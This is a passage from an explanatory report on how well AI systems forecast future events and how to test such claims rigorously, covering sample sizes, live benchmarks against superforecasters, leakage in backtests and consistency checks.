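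(*b* − *x*)² − (*p* − *x*)² = *b*² − *p*² − 2*x*(*b* − *p*)

Only *x* is random, so the standard deviation is 2|*b* − *p*|√(*q*(1 − *q*)), where *q* is the event's true probability. If the two forecasts differ by 15 percentage points and the event has even odds, the standard deviation is 0.15, and the average over *n* questions has a standard error of 0.15/√*n*. A one-sided test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement *α* if *α* is about 2.49 standard errors, which requires *n* ≈ 0.139/*α*² questions.

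| True improvement in Brier score | Independent questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 56 |
| 0.03 | 155 |
| 0.02 | 348 |
| 0.01 | 1,392 |
| 0.005 | 5,567 |

Many published comparisons are too small by this standard. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov mention a study by Schoenegger and colleagues that found no significant difference between a group of 12 language models and a human crowd. It used 31 questions, enough to detect a difference of about 0.07 on the same assumptions. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, used 464 questions, enough to detect a difference of about 0.017. In a live test on 64 markets, Alur and colleagues' system scored 0.100 and the market 0.111. They rightly said that 64 markets were too few to distinguish the two, since detecting a gap of that size would take more than 1,100 questions.

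The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but linked questions provide less information than independent ones. Suppose that 350 questions come in groups of ten, with each group about a single event, and that the system's improvements over the crowd have a correlation of 0.3 within each group. The standard correction divides the number of questions by 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 350 questions provide only as much information as about 95 independent ones.

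Language models also add randomness, because the same model can give different probabilities when asked the same question twice. Alur and colleagues found that scores from single forecasts varied noticeably from run to run even when averaged over 1,610 forecasts, so they combine ten forecasts per question.

A test with enough questions to evaluate one system may have too few to evaluate a whole leaderboard, because some entries will look good by luck. Dominus compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the prices in their prompts. After correcting for the number of comparisons, 442 were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better. Without the correction, two were significantly better, about as many as chance would produce among the entries that were not clearly worse.

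## How well does AI forecast events that have not yet happened?

By late 2026, the best AI systems were forecasting short-range questions about public events roughly as well as the best human forecasters. The main evidence comes from two live benchmarks, ForecastBench and Metaculus's FutureEval. Neither has shown AI to be clearly better or can yet show that AI and the best human forecasters are equal.

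### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute adds new questions to ForecastBench's question bank every night and draws a fresh set from it every two weeks. AI teams receive each set only 24 hours before their forecasts are due (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, *ForecastBench*, 2025). The original sets had 1,000 questions, too many for people to answer by hand in a day. For a template question, such as whether a country will have more protests than last month, forecasters give a probability for each of eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead. The overall score is the average of two Brier scores, one for template questions and one for market questions.

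In July 2024, 39 superforecasters and 500 members of the public answered 200 of the questions. The table gives the Brier scores (lower is better) for each group's median forecast and for the best model at the time.

| Forecaster | Template questions | Market questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| General public | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given market prices | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |
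| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without them | 0.138 | 0.133 | 0.136 |

If the superforecasters and the best model had been equally good, an overall gap this large would have occurred by chance less than once in a thousand times (p < 0.001). Some of the market questions were still open, so Karger and colleagues scored those against the crowd's latest forecast. But the superforecasters also led on the template questions, which were all scored against actual outcomes.

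In October 2025 the superforecasters were still ahead of the best model, GPT-4.5. Bastani and colleagues scored the superforecasters at 0.081 and GPT-4.5 at 0.101, where lower is better. These scores are adjusted for difficulty, so they aren't comparable with those in the table.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had "likely reached parity" with superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, combines forecasts from several models and has another model review the reasoning. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was between 14% and 16%. The institute therefore could not show that any of these systems differed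 in accuracy from the superforecasters.

Cassi's system was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions, but its lead was tiny. Dominus calculated in August that Cassi's system beat the market's Brier score by 0.022 and the superforecasters beat the market's by 0.017, each with a margin of error of about 0.017. The superforecasters' figure is based on only 57 resolved questions. Even if both forecast the same questions, reliably detecting a difference of 0.005 would take more than 5,000 questions.

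But the superforecasters and the AI systems answered different questions. The institute extrapolates statistically from one set to the other, and it acknowledges that this becomes less reliable over time.

Good Judgment objects that the superforecasters worked "largely alone, with minimal updating", and its own research shows that teams do better. This overstates the problem, because halfway through the nine-day exercise the superforecasters could read and discuss each other's forecasts. But only eight people on average answered each question, and nobody could revise a forecast after the nine days. People also have better tools now. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) cites a study of 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo improved human forecasts by 24 to 28%. Superforecasters in 2026 might therefore be harder to match than those of 2024. The institute planned to test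 this with a new human round in autumn 2026.

AI's lead looks firmer on template questions. In July, 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only those questions. However, a system joins that leaderboard about ten days after it submits forecasts, and only its one-week forecasts can have resolved by then.

### Ten professionals against the ten best bots

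FutureEval avoids the main weakness of ForecastBench because people and AI systems answer the same questions at nearly the same time. Metaculus runs it as a series of tournaments open to any developer with a forecasting bot. The spring 2026 tournament had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus chose for their track records on its site, answered 99 of them.

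According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the professionals had three days for each question and could see and discuss each other's forecasts. The bots had only the last 90 minutes of that period and could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus picked the ten best bots by their scores on the other 198 questions, so a bot could not get onto the team through luck on the questions both teams answered. It then combined each team's forecasts into one, using the median for yes/no questions.

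The *head-to-head score* compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

100 × ln(bot team's probability / professionals' probability)

If the bots give an event a 60% chance, the professionals give it 70%, and it happens, the score is 100 × ln(0.6/0.7), or about −15. A negative average means the professionals did better. An average of −20 means the bots typically gave the true outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, and an average of −1.25 means about 1% less.

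| Season | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The scores up to spring come from Metaculus. The last score comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), and its interval is an estimate based on Wilson's p-value of 0.935.

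The bots clearly improved between mid-2025 and spring 2026, since the confidence intervals for those seasons are far apart. It is much less clear that they have caught up. The p-value of 0.935 means that if the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points in 93.5% of such tournaments. It is not the probability that they are equally good. Even if the bots were really five points worse, the summer tournament could easily have ended with the same score.

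In the same series, the professionals' 8.9-point lead in late 2024 was not statistically significant either. Concluding from this that the bots were equal would have been a mistake, since the professionals won by 20 points two seasons later.

To show that two teams are practically equal, researchers must choose in advance the largest gap they would ignore, then show that the whole confidence interval lies within it. With a limit of five points, the spring result would just have passed, and the summer result would have failed because it is less precise, though closer to zero. An average of the two seasons that gives more weight to the more precise one is about −1.0, with an interval of roughly −4.1 to 2.1. The best bots as a team are therefore probably within a few points of the professionals, in either direction.

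This applies only to a selected team of bots. In spring, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the professional team. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

Individual professionals also did better than individual bots. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. But the professionals had an advantage, because each could read what the other nine thought, while the bots could not see anyone else's forecasts. The bots had a smaller advantage because they always answered at the last minute, with the latest news.

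Metaculus also reports that the professionals did better on 64% of the spring questions, while the bots tended to have larger margins when they won. The bots were ahead on numeric questions and behind on yes/no and multiple-choice questions, although these samples were small. When the answer had to be a whole number, some developers put all the probability on whole numbers, which is tedious for a person to do with a mouse. This may explain some of the bots' success on numeric questions. Metaculus changed the format of whole-number questions when it found them.

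### The Metaculus Cup and other live contests

People and bots also compete directly in the Metaculus Cup, which has about fifty questions a season. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third, according to Scott Alexander's July 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. On 20 August, with the summer Cup still under way, a bot called laertes was first and bots held five of the top ten places, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026).

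De Neufville, a forecaster, wrote a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people, but now thinks they are close. De Neufville works with Preseen, but also cautions that these contests are more like exhibition matches than strict tests.

A Cup ranking depends heavily on luck because there are so few questions. Only two of the ten best people from the spring Cup were in the top ten partway through the summer Cup, and one of Preseen's bots had fallen to 40th. Rankings can also seem more impressive than they are. A simple bot that Metaculus runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd out of 1,130 in the spring Cup, but most entrants skipped many questions. The bot also ranked 33rd among the 54 entrants who answered more than three quarters of the questions.

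Other live benchmarks mostly compare AI systems with each other. FutureX tests them on upcoming events at four levels of difficulty. Wizwand's *Future Prediction on FUTUREX March 2026 Week 3 slice*, a page that tracks published results, lists Milkyway first with 60.9 points out of 100. It scored 71 on the easiest level and 46 on the hardest. Four other systems built on the same model, GPT-5.4, scored between 45 and 58, so the software around a model strongly affects its score. The tracker dates these results to April, after the week in question, so they count as live only if the systems answered in March. Prophet Arena scores models on events that are open for betting. Metaculus reports that Foresight-32B, a fairly small model trained for forecasting, reached first place there on sports.

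Neither result shows how AI compares with people, and both come from the first half of 2026 or earlier. The results of every live test lag behind the newest models. For example, nine of the top ten developers who answered Metaculus's survey after the spring tournament had used GPT-5.4, which is no longer among OpenAI's strongest models.

### Trading profits

Some developers cite trading profits instead of scores. In the July post, Alexander reports what two founders of forecasting companies said at a conference. One, from Preseen, said that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market. The other, from FutureSearch, said that the company was beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on whether the market rises or falls. Alexander gives no period for the second claim and no trading records for either. He believes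 both founders, but they sell forecasts and so benefit if people believe these claims.

Reports like these are subject to survivorship bias. A founder whose bot lost its $35 is unlikely to talk about it at a conference, so we hear from the winners and don't know how many others tried. The bias matters less when the result would be very unlikely by luck alone.

Suppose the yearly returns of such stock portfolios typically vary by 15 percentage points around the market's, and that none of the companies has any skill. About one in twenty would still beat the market by 25% in a given year. If forty companies tried, about two could truthfully report such a result.

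Luck is a worse explanation for the Kalshi story. Turning $35 into $2 million means multiplying it by about 57,000. If every bet is fairly priced, no betting strategy has more than a one-in-57,000 chance of doing that. One or two of 100,000 gamblers might manage it, but it would be surprising to find one of them among the few companies that build forecasting bots. If the account is accurate and complete, the bot very probably had a real advantage.

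That advantage may not have come from forecasting better than a good human. Alexander points out that many people can beat prediction markets if they spend hours on each bet, while a bot can search hundreds of markets a week for mistakes. The founder said he couldn't repeat his success because his bot had already taken the easy profits and similar bots were now competing for the rest. Traders also choose which markets to bet on, while a benchmark requires a forecast for every question. This may be why bots can profit on Kalshi even though Dominus, after correcting for the number of tests, found no ForecastBench entry that clearly beat the market prices.

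### Which earlier claims came true

The 2024 claim that a bot based on GPT-4o was "superhuman", meaning about as accurate as Metaculus's crowd, was premature. A simple GPT-4o bot ranked fourth among the bots in FutureEval's first season, so GPT-4o was competitive with anything else available, yet the ten best bots together clearly lost to professional forecasters. Professionals are a higher standard than the crowd, but in May 2026, models run without elaborate software were still only approaching the crowd's accuracy on Metaculus's leaderboard.

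Alur and colleagues' 2025 claim that their system matched superforecasters is harder to judge. In a backtest on two ForecastBench rounds, the system scored 0.108 and the superforecasters 0.111. Superforecasters were well ahead on the live leaderboard that October, but it was only then opening to outside systems, so its ranking can't refute the claim. In May 2026 Metaculus still distrusted all claims of parity based on backtests, but there was almost no gap between AI and human forecasters in its next two tournaments.

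The early claims roughly matched what much stronger models achieved one or two years later, but this doesn't make the backtests behind them reliable. Projections from live scores were more accurate. In October 2025, the institute extended the trend on ForecastBench and estimated that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. It announced likely parity four months before the central date.

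A more sceptical prediction by Kapoor and Narayanan, who documented leakage across the sciences, also has not been ruled out. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They argue that much of the remaining error is due to chance, which no forecaster can remove. Alexander expects the next year or two to show whether they are right. Their prediction will look right if bots stop improving at about the level of the best people.

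### Questions that the tests leave out

By November 2026, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters "equal or beat" top people on traditional questions, which is slightly stronger than the FutureEval results support. Alexander mainly discusses how far this success extends to other kinds of question, drawing on conversations with researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute.

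Nearly all the evidence from live forecasts concerns the near future. The questions in FutureEval's spring tournament resolved within about five months. ForecastBench collects ten-year forecasts, but none can be scored until 2034. For his July post, Alexander asked how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. FutureSearch's system put the probability at 7%, Preseen's at 8.8%, and a human superforecaster at between 5% and 10%. Their agreement is reassuring, but all three could be wrong in the same way.

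*Conditional* questions ask how likely one event is if another happens, such as a stock market crash if the Democrats win an election. Governments and companies often need these forecasts to choose between policies. The forecasts are hard to score because each counts only if its condition comes true. Alexander reports that, about a year earlier, the institute tested AI on conditional questions and found that it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The researchers thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters and were preparing a new benchmark.

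The first ForecastBench results suggested a related weakness in estimating how likely two events are to happen together. Half of the original questions asked for the probability of combinations, such as a recession and a record stock market in the same period. GPT-4o, the best model on these, scored 0.130. The superforecasters had not answered them, so Karger and colleagues multiplied their separate forecasts as if the events were unrelated, which still gave a better score of 0.076. A forecaster who can't estimate the probability of both events can't give a reliable conditional forecast, because the probability of B given A is the probability of both divided by the probability of A.

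A *causal* question is even harder. Voters may elect Democrats because the economy is already bad, and it may then stay bad. A forecaster who expects this should give a weak economy a higher probability if the Democrats win, even if they would do nothing to weaken it. No live test can settle how the Democrats themselves affected the economy, because we never see the same year with the other party in power.

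*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) tests forecasting in Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which rival civilisations found cities, trade and fight. Models read a report on the game at turn 60 and forecast its later state. The researchers can also reload the saved game, change one thing, such as a civilisation's form of government, and play it forward again. Because the computer generates each future, no model can have read about it, and the researchers can score forecasts without waiting months.

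Models did poorly in the longer games. The average Brier score of nine models was 0.205 for events 30 turns ahead and 0.287 for events 150 turns ahead. At 150 turns, they would have done better by answering 50% every time, which scores 0.25. GPT-5.1 did best, so newer models may do better.

Freeciv also allows tests of rare events, which live benchmarks seldom include. Lee and colleagues cite an analysis in which a model estimated a level that each civilisation's treasury had only a 10% chance of falling below. In long-range forecasts, about half of the treasuries fell below that level. A model that underestimated real-world financial collapse this badly could still rank high on ForecastBench, because few of the benchmark's questions would involve such a collapse. But Freeciv has fixed rules and computer-controlled opponents, and Lee and colleagues warn that skill in the game may not carry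 over to a world of people who adapt.

Forecasters may also be systematically wrong about AI progress. Alexander writes that both human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, which are famous open problems in mathematics, before the end of the year. Alexander counts this forecast among their failures. One such miss proves little, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, but repeated underestimates are stronger evidence of a problem. Alexander notes that some experts don't think there is one.

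## What should a trustworthy test of AI forecasting require?

How strict a test must be depends on the claim it is meant to support. Showing that a program forecasts takes much more evidence than showing that it classifies past cases. Advice from researchers who build and criticise such tests fits a four-level scale, strongest first.

| Test | Main requirement | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
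| Live test | An outsider holds the dated forecasts before the outcomes exist | "The system forecasts events of this kind" |
| Sealed backtest | A frozen snapshot of documents, and a model released before the events | "The system would have forecast these events this well" |
| Adjusted backtest | An estimate of how much the model gained from outcomes it may have learned | "The system would have forecast them about this well, if the estimate's assumption holds" |
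| Audited later text | A check for hints in case descriptions that someone wrote after the outcome | "The system classifies past cases" |

A test is only as trustworthy as its leakiest part. If researchers combine a perfect archive of old news with case descriptions taken from finished judgments, the descriptions can still leak the outcomes, so the researchers can claim only that the model classifies cases, not that it forecasts them.

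### Why a live test ranks highest

Medvedeva and McBride write that the "most dependable method" is to collect data on pending cases and wait for the rulings. Zhang and Stadie also prefer live tests where possible.

A sealed backtest keeps later information out of the model and its searches, but the developers still know what happened. Arnott, Harvey and Markowitz (2018), in *A Backtesting Protocol in the Era of Machine Learning*, raised this problem about the backtests investors use to choose trading rules. Researchers have lived through the years they test on, so "the only true out of sample is the live trading experience". A forecasting developer who remembers 2020 might instruct a program to consider pandemics and then test it on questions from 2019. Developers can legitimately use a new method on old questions, as long as they don't choose it because it gets those questions right.

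Arnott and colleagues illustrate the danger with a strategy that bought American shares with S as the third letter of their ticker symbol and bet against those with U. It returned nearly 6% a year over five decades, and did even better from 1989 to 2015 than in the earlier period on which it was supposedly developed. They found this meaningless strategy by trying every combination of letters, and with that many attempts some will do well in both periods by luck.

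Choosing the highest-scoring of several prompts can also make a program look better than it is. Suppose researchers test twenty equally good versions of a program, each with a different prompt, on 350 independent questions, and each version's improvement over the crowd has a standard deviation of 0.15 per question. Chance then shifts each version's average by about 0.008, and the highest-scoring version will look about 0.015 better than it is. The effect is smaller if the versions make similar errors, as versions of one program usually do.

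Arnott and colleagues tell researchers to record everything they try, fix the test period in advance and keep awkward data. If researchers modify a model until it passes on held-back data, that data no longer provides an independent test. Arnott and colleagues cite a study of eight popular investment strategies whose average return was 5.8% a year before publication and 2.4% afterwards. Part of that fall may have come from other investors copying the strategies, so it doesn't measure overfitting alone.

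Live tests also need rules against selective reporting. A developer could enter twenty versions and advertise only the best one, so developers should name the version to be judged in advance, and every forecast it makes should count. Even then, the result applies only to similar questions over similar periods, so a good record on next month's elections is weak evidence of skill at forecasting the climate in 2040.

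### What a backtest needs

A sealed backtest needs a model that was released before the events and has not changed since. The archive should enforce the as-of date itself, so that the cutoff doesn't depend on the model following instructions. The Reddit archive that Ye and colleagues built for *Hindcast* does this.

A trustworthy test should also follow the rules that Paleka and colleagues propose for questions. Every possible answer must be checkable by the time of the test, and the test should cover several periods with different as-of dates. They also recommend reporting at least the Brier score, the logarithmic score and calibration. *Hindcast* meets the requirements for the archive and the model, but it selected questions by how well the posts supported the known outcome. It would need a new set of questions to support the claim that a model "would have forecast" an outcome.

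If a model may have learned the outcomes, Zhang and Stadie ask for "one defensible reference", such as a reliable training cutoff or a comparable model that can't have seen the outcomes. Researchers can then add the estimated inflation to the measured Brier score. Suppose a system scores 0.150, the crowd scores 0.160, and the estimated inflation is 0.020, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.040. The system's adjusted score is 0.170, with an interval from 0.150 to 0.190 that reflects only the uncertainty in the leakage estimate. Its lower measured score is therefore not good evidence that it forecasts better than the crowd.

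Zhang and Stadie want researchers to state the assumption behind their adjustment for leakage and to show how the result changes if the cutoff date is wrong. Researchers should report an estimate that holds only around the cutoff, but should not use it to correct the whole score. If they find no leakage, they should report the smallest leak they could have detected.

These adjustments deal only with training leakage, so the searches, questions and case descriptions must still be free of later information. Checking search results reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it. For *LEAF* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, 47 specialists examined 500 tasks and found later information at a rate of 8.6% with unverified search and 1.6% after two AI agents had cross-checked the material. More than 60% of the remaining errors were of a day or less, but a day is enough to reveal the answer if the as-of date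 is the eve of an election.

### The person who will use the forecast

An as-of date is useful only if somebody would want the forecast on that date. Under Medvedeva and McBride's checklist for predicting court decisions, developers therefore first establish who will use the system, for what purpose and at what stage of the case. Developers then check that the test inputs match the information that user would have at that stage. The checklist also covers whether the user needs an explanation and what harm a wrong prediction could do.

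Whether a document counts as a leak depends on who the forecast is for. The Strasbourg court writes its summary of a complaint only after receiving the complaint, so a forecast made from the summary can help applicants decide whether to settle, but it can't help people decide whether to apply. They have only their own account and the rulings of their national courts, usually in their own language. A law firm advising a client might use its own written submissions.

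These restrictions apply only to the test. Medvedeva and McBride accept that a program may learn from finished judgments, which might even improve it, as long as the test uses only material from before the decision. Developers can therefore still train on the millions of published judgments.

### What to report

Readers can judge a test only if its authors describe it fully, and many don't. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites an audit of 12 benchmark papers that found large gaps in reporting. Some papers didn't describe the software around the model. Eight tested agents, which can use tools such as web search, and none of those reported what the models cost to run. Xu and colleagues decided against ranking systems across papers, partly because of these gaps.

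A minimum report would cover the following:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| As-of date | The date for each question, and why a user would want a forecast then |
| Inputs | Who wrote each one, when, and whether anyone could have changed it later |
| Model | Exact version, release date, stated training cutoff and system prompt |
| Retrieval | Stored or live search, how it enforces the date, and the results of any leak check |
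| Questions | Who wrote them and when, how many each filter removed, and whether a filter used the outcome |
| Human baseline | Who forecast, on what date, with what information, and whether they could revise |
| Simple baselines | Scores for the base rate and for a model that sees only the question |
| Uncertainty | A confidence interval that allows for linked questions |
| Attempts and cost | How many versions the researchers tried, and what a forecast costs |

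Base rates matter because they depend on which questions researchers choose. Ye and colleagues started with 3,427 Polymarket questions, of which 83% had resolved "no", and ended with a balanced set of 216. Always answering "no" would be 83% accurate on the first set and 51% accurate on the second, so an accuracy of 80% would be poor on the first but impressive on the second.

Zhang and Stadie use a *cluster bootstrap* to allow for linked questions. They group questions by source and month, then draw whole groups at random, with repeats allowed, until they have as many groups as before. They calculate the score for this new set and repeat the process many times. The middle 95% of the scores gives a confidence interval. This interval is usually wider than if they had drawn questions singly, because linked questions enter or leave the set together. The grouping has to match the real links, though.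 An election can affect questions on several sites over many months, and grouping by source and month would treat those in different groups as independent.

### Checking forecasts before anything happens

Some errors show up before any outcome is known. If a forecaster gives rain tomorrow a 70% chance and no rain a 50% chance, at least one of the numbers is wrong. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into an automated test in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*.

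Suppose a forecaster thinks that the Democrats and the Republicans each have a 60% chance of winning the same presidential election. One ticket pays $1 if the Democrats win, and another pays $1 if the Republicans win. The forecaster should be willing to pay 60 cents for each, or $1.20 for both. At most one ticket will pay out, so the forecaster loses at least 20 cents whoever wins. The seller makes a guaranteed profit, which economists call *arbitrage*.

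The study measures incoherence by the profit that a trader could guarantee against a particular kind of automated market. If *p* is the probability given to an event and *q* the probability given to its opposite, the guaranteed profit is

−2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*))

This is zero when *p* and *q* add up to 1. The pairs 50% and 60%, and 89% and 1%, are both ten points away from a total of 100%. The first pair gives 0.01, which the researchers set as the threshold for failing a check, while the second gives 0.057. The measure is stricter near 0% and 100% because a mistake there matters more. For example, an event with a 1% chance is very different from one with an 11% chance.

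Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues used ten rules of this kind to test forecasters built on 2024 models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They then compared each forecaster's incoherence with its Brier score on resolved questions. The table gives the correlation for some of the rules. A positive number means that less coherent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

| Rule | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions written from news |
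|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A and B) fits with P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Same probability after rewording | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| P(A or B) fits with P(A) and P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The correlation of 0.92 is the highest of 40 that the study reports, so it may be partly due to luck. But the same rule also did well on the news questions, so luck probably doesn't explain all of it. A more serious problem is that better models tend to be both more coherent and more accurate. Errors on MMLU, a general knowledge test that involves no forecasting, had correlations with the Brier score of 0.55 and 0.38 on the same two sets. The ten rules together had only slightly higher correlations, although a second measure of incoherence in the study reached 0.85 and 0.66.

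Coherent forecasts can still be inaccurate. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes several of the checks, including the one that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. Someone who gives the Democrats 90% and the Republicans 10% is coherent even if the Republicans win. The researchers also tried to improve GPT-4o mini by adjusting its forecasts until they agreed with each other. This made the forecasts more coherent on the rules used for the adjustment, but didn't reliably improve their accuracy or their coherence on other rules.

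A consistency check can expose a bad forecaster but can't prove that a forecaster is good. It is most useful when outcomes are slow to arrive or may never arrive, as with conditional questions. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve in or before 2028, which researchers can use now without risk that the outcomes have leaked.

### Auditing a claim of 90% accuracy

Suppose a paper from mid-2026 announces a system that "predicts employment tribunal rulings with 90% accuracy" and could help workers decide whether to sue. The authors tested it on 500 claims from 200 British judgments of 2025. A language model summarised each case from the published judgment, with instructions to leave out the result. The system's own model came out in March 2026 and has a stated cutoff of December 2025. It could search the web with a date filter set to the day before each ruling.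 The authors left out 150 claims they found unclear and chose the best of ten prompts by its score on the test claims.

1. **Base rate.** The workers lost 400 of the 500 claims, so always answering "loss" would be 80% accurate. The system's advantage is ten points.
2. **User.** Workers decide whether to sue months before a hearing. The day before the ruling is the wrong as-of date for them, even if nothing leaks.
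3. **Inputs.** The summaries come from the judgments, so the paper can claim only classification. Having lawyers remove the remaining hints would make the result more informative, but the summaries would still contain the judge's choice of facts.
4. **Model.** All the rulings came before the model's cutoff and release, so it may have learned some of them. A model released before 2025 would rule this out.
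5. **Search.** A date filter lets later pages through. The authors could rerun the test without search and see how far accuracy falls, although some of the fall would come from losing legitimate information.
6. **Selection.** If the system would have been right on half of the 150 missing claims, its accuracy on all 650 would be 81%. The authors should score those claims too, or show that whoever removed them didn't know the results.
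7. **Question-only baseline.** Suppose a simple program that sees only the type of claim, such as unpaid wages, gets 84% right. The summaries and searches then account for at most six of the ten points.
8. **Uncertainty.** With 500 independent claims, the margin of error would be about 2.6 percentage points. If claims in the same judgment have a correlation of 0.5, the 500 provide only as much information as about 286, and the margin grows to 3.5 points. This still ignores the choice among ten prompts.

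The authors could fairly write that their system identified the outcomes of 90% of the claims they found clear, that it worked from summaries of finished judgments, and that always answering "loss" would have been right for 80%.

To claim that the system would have forecast the rulings, researchers would need to test a model that predates them, without live search, on the forms in which workers and employers stated their cases. If they tested it on 100 claims with the same base rate and it got 82% right, the margin of error would be about 7.5 points, too wide to show any advantage over always answering "loss". To claim that the system can forecast rulings, they would have to run it on pending claims and compare its predictions with the eventual decisions.

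An accuracy of 90% in predicting court decisions should raise suspicion, because the 12 papers in Medvedeva and McBride's survey that used suitable data reported accuracies between 56% and 79%. This comparison is only a rough guide, since courts have different base rates.

### What strict tests cost

The invented authors would struggle to get even 100 forms. Access to pre-decision material varies by court. Denmark, for example, publishes Supreme Court cases together with the lower courts' decisions. Researchers can use a lower court's decision to forecast the outcome of an appeal, but only for cases that somebody appealed. Law firms could test systems on their own submissions, although confidentiality would often prevent outsiders from checking the results.

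Questions about world events are easier to get, but there are still too few good ones. Between 1,000 and 6,000 questions resolved on Manifold each month in the second half of 2024. According to Paleka and colleagues, in each month more than half of these had fewer than 12 forecasters, and some were about things like whether the question's creator would lift weights that day. Removing unpopular questions also removes many reasonable ones, especially those that resolve quickly.

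Sealed backtests are becoming harder to run on current models because developers replace models faster, so fewer events happen while each model is still of interest. A test that covers only three months also can't show how well a system forecasts a year ahead, and a live test of year-ahead forecasts would take a year.

Developers can't wait for a live test to finish each time they want to know whether a small change has helped. For daily work, they can use an ordinary backtest and consistency checks on open questions, as long as they don't publish the results as evidence of forecasting ability. When they have settled on a version, they can run it once on a sealed backtest they have never used and enter it in a live test at the same time. If it fails and they change it, they need new questions for the next sealed backtest, so clean questions are too valuable to use on small decisions.

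A test can also be too strict. Arnott and colleagues point out that investors could avoid every false discovery by rejecting every strategy, but they would lose the good ones too. An adjusted backtest may be enough for a company choosing between two versions of its own software, since it can reverse the choice next month. A court deciding which applications to hear first should wait for results on pending cases, because a mistake could delay someone's case by years.
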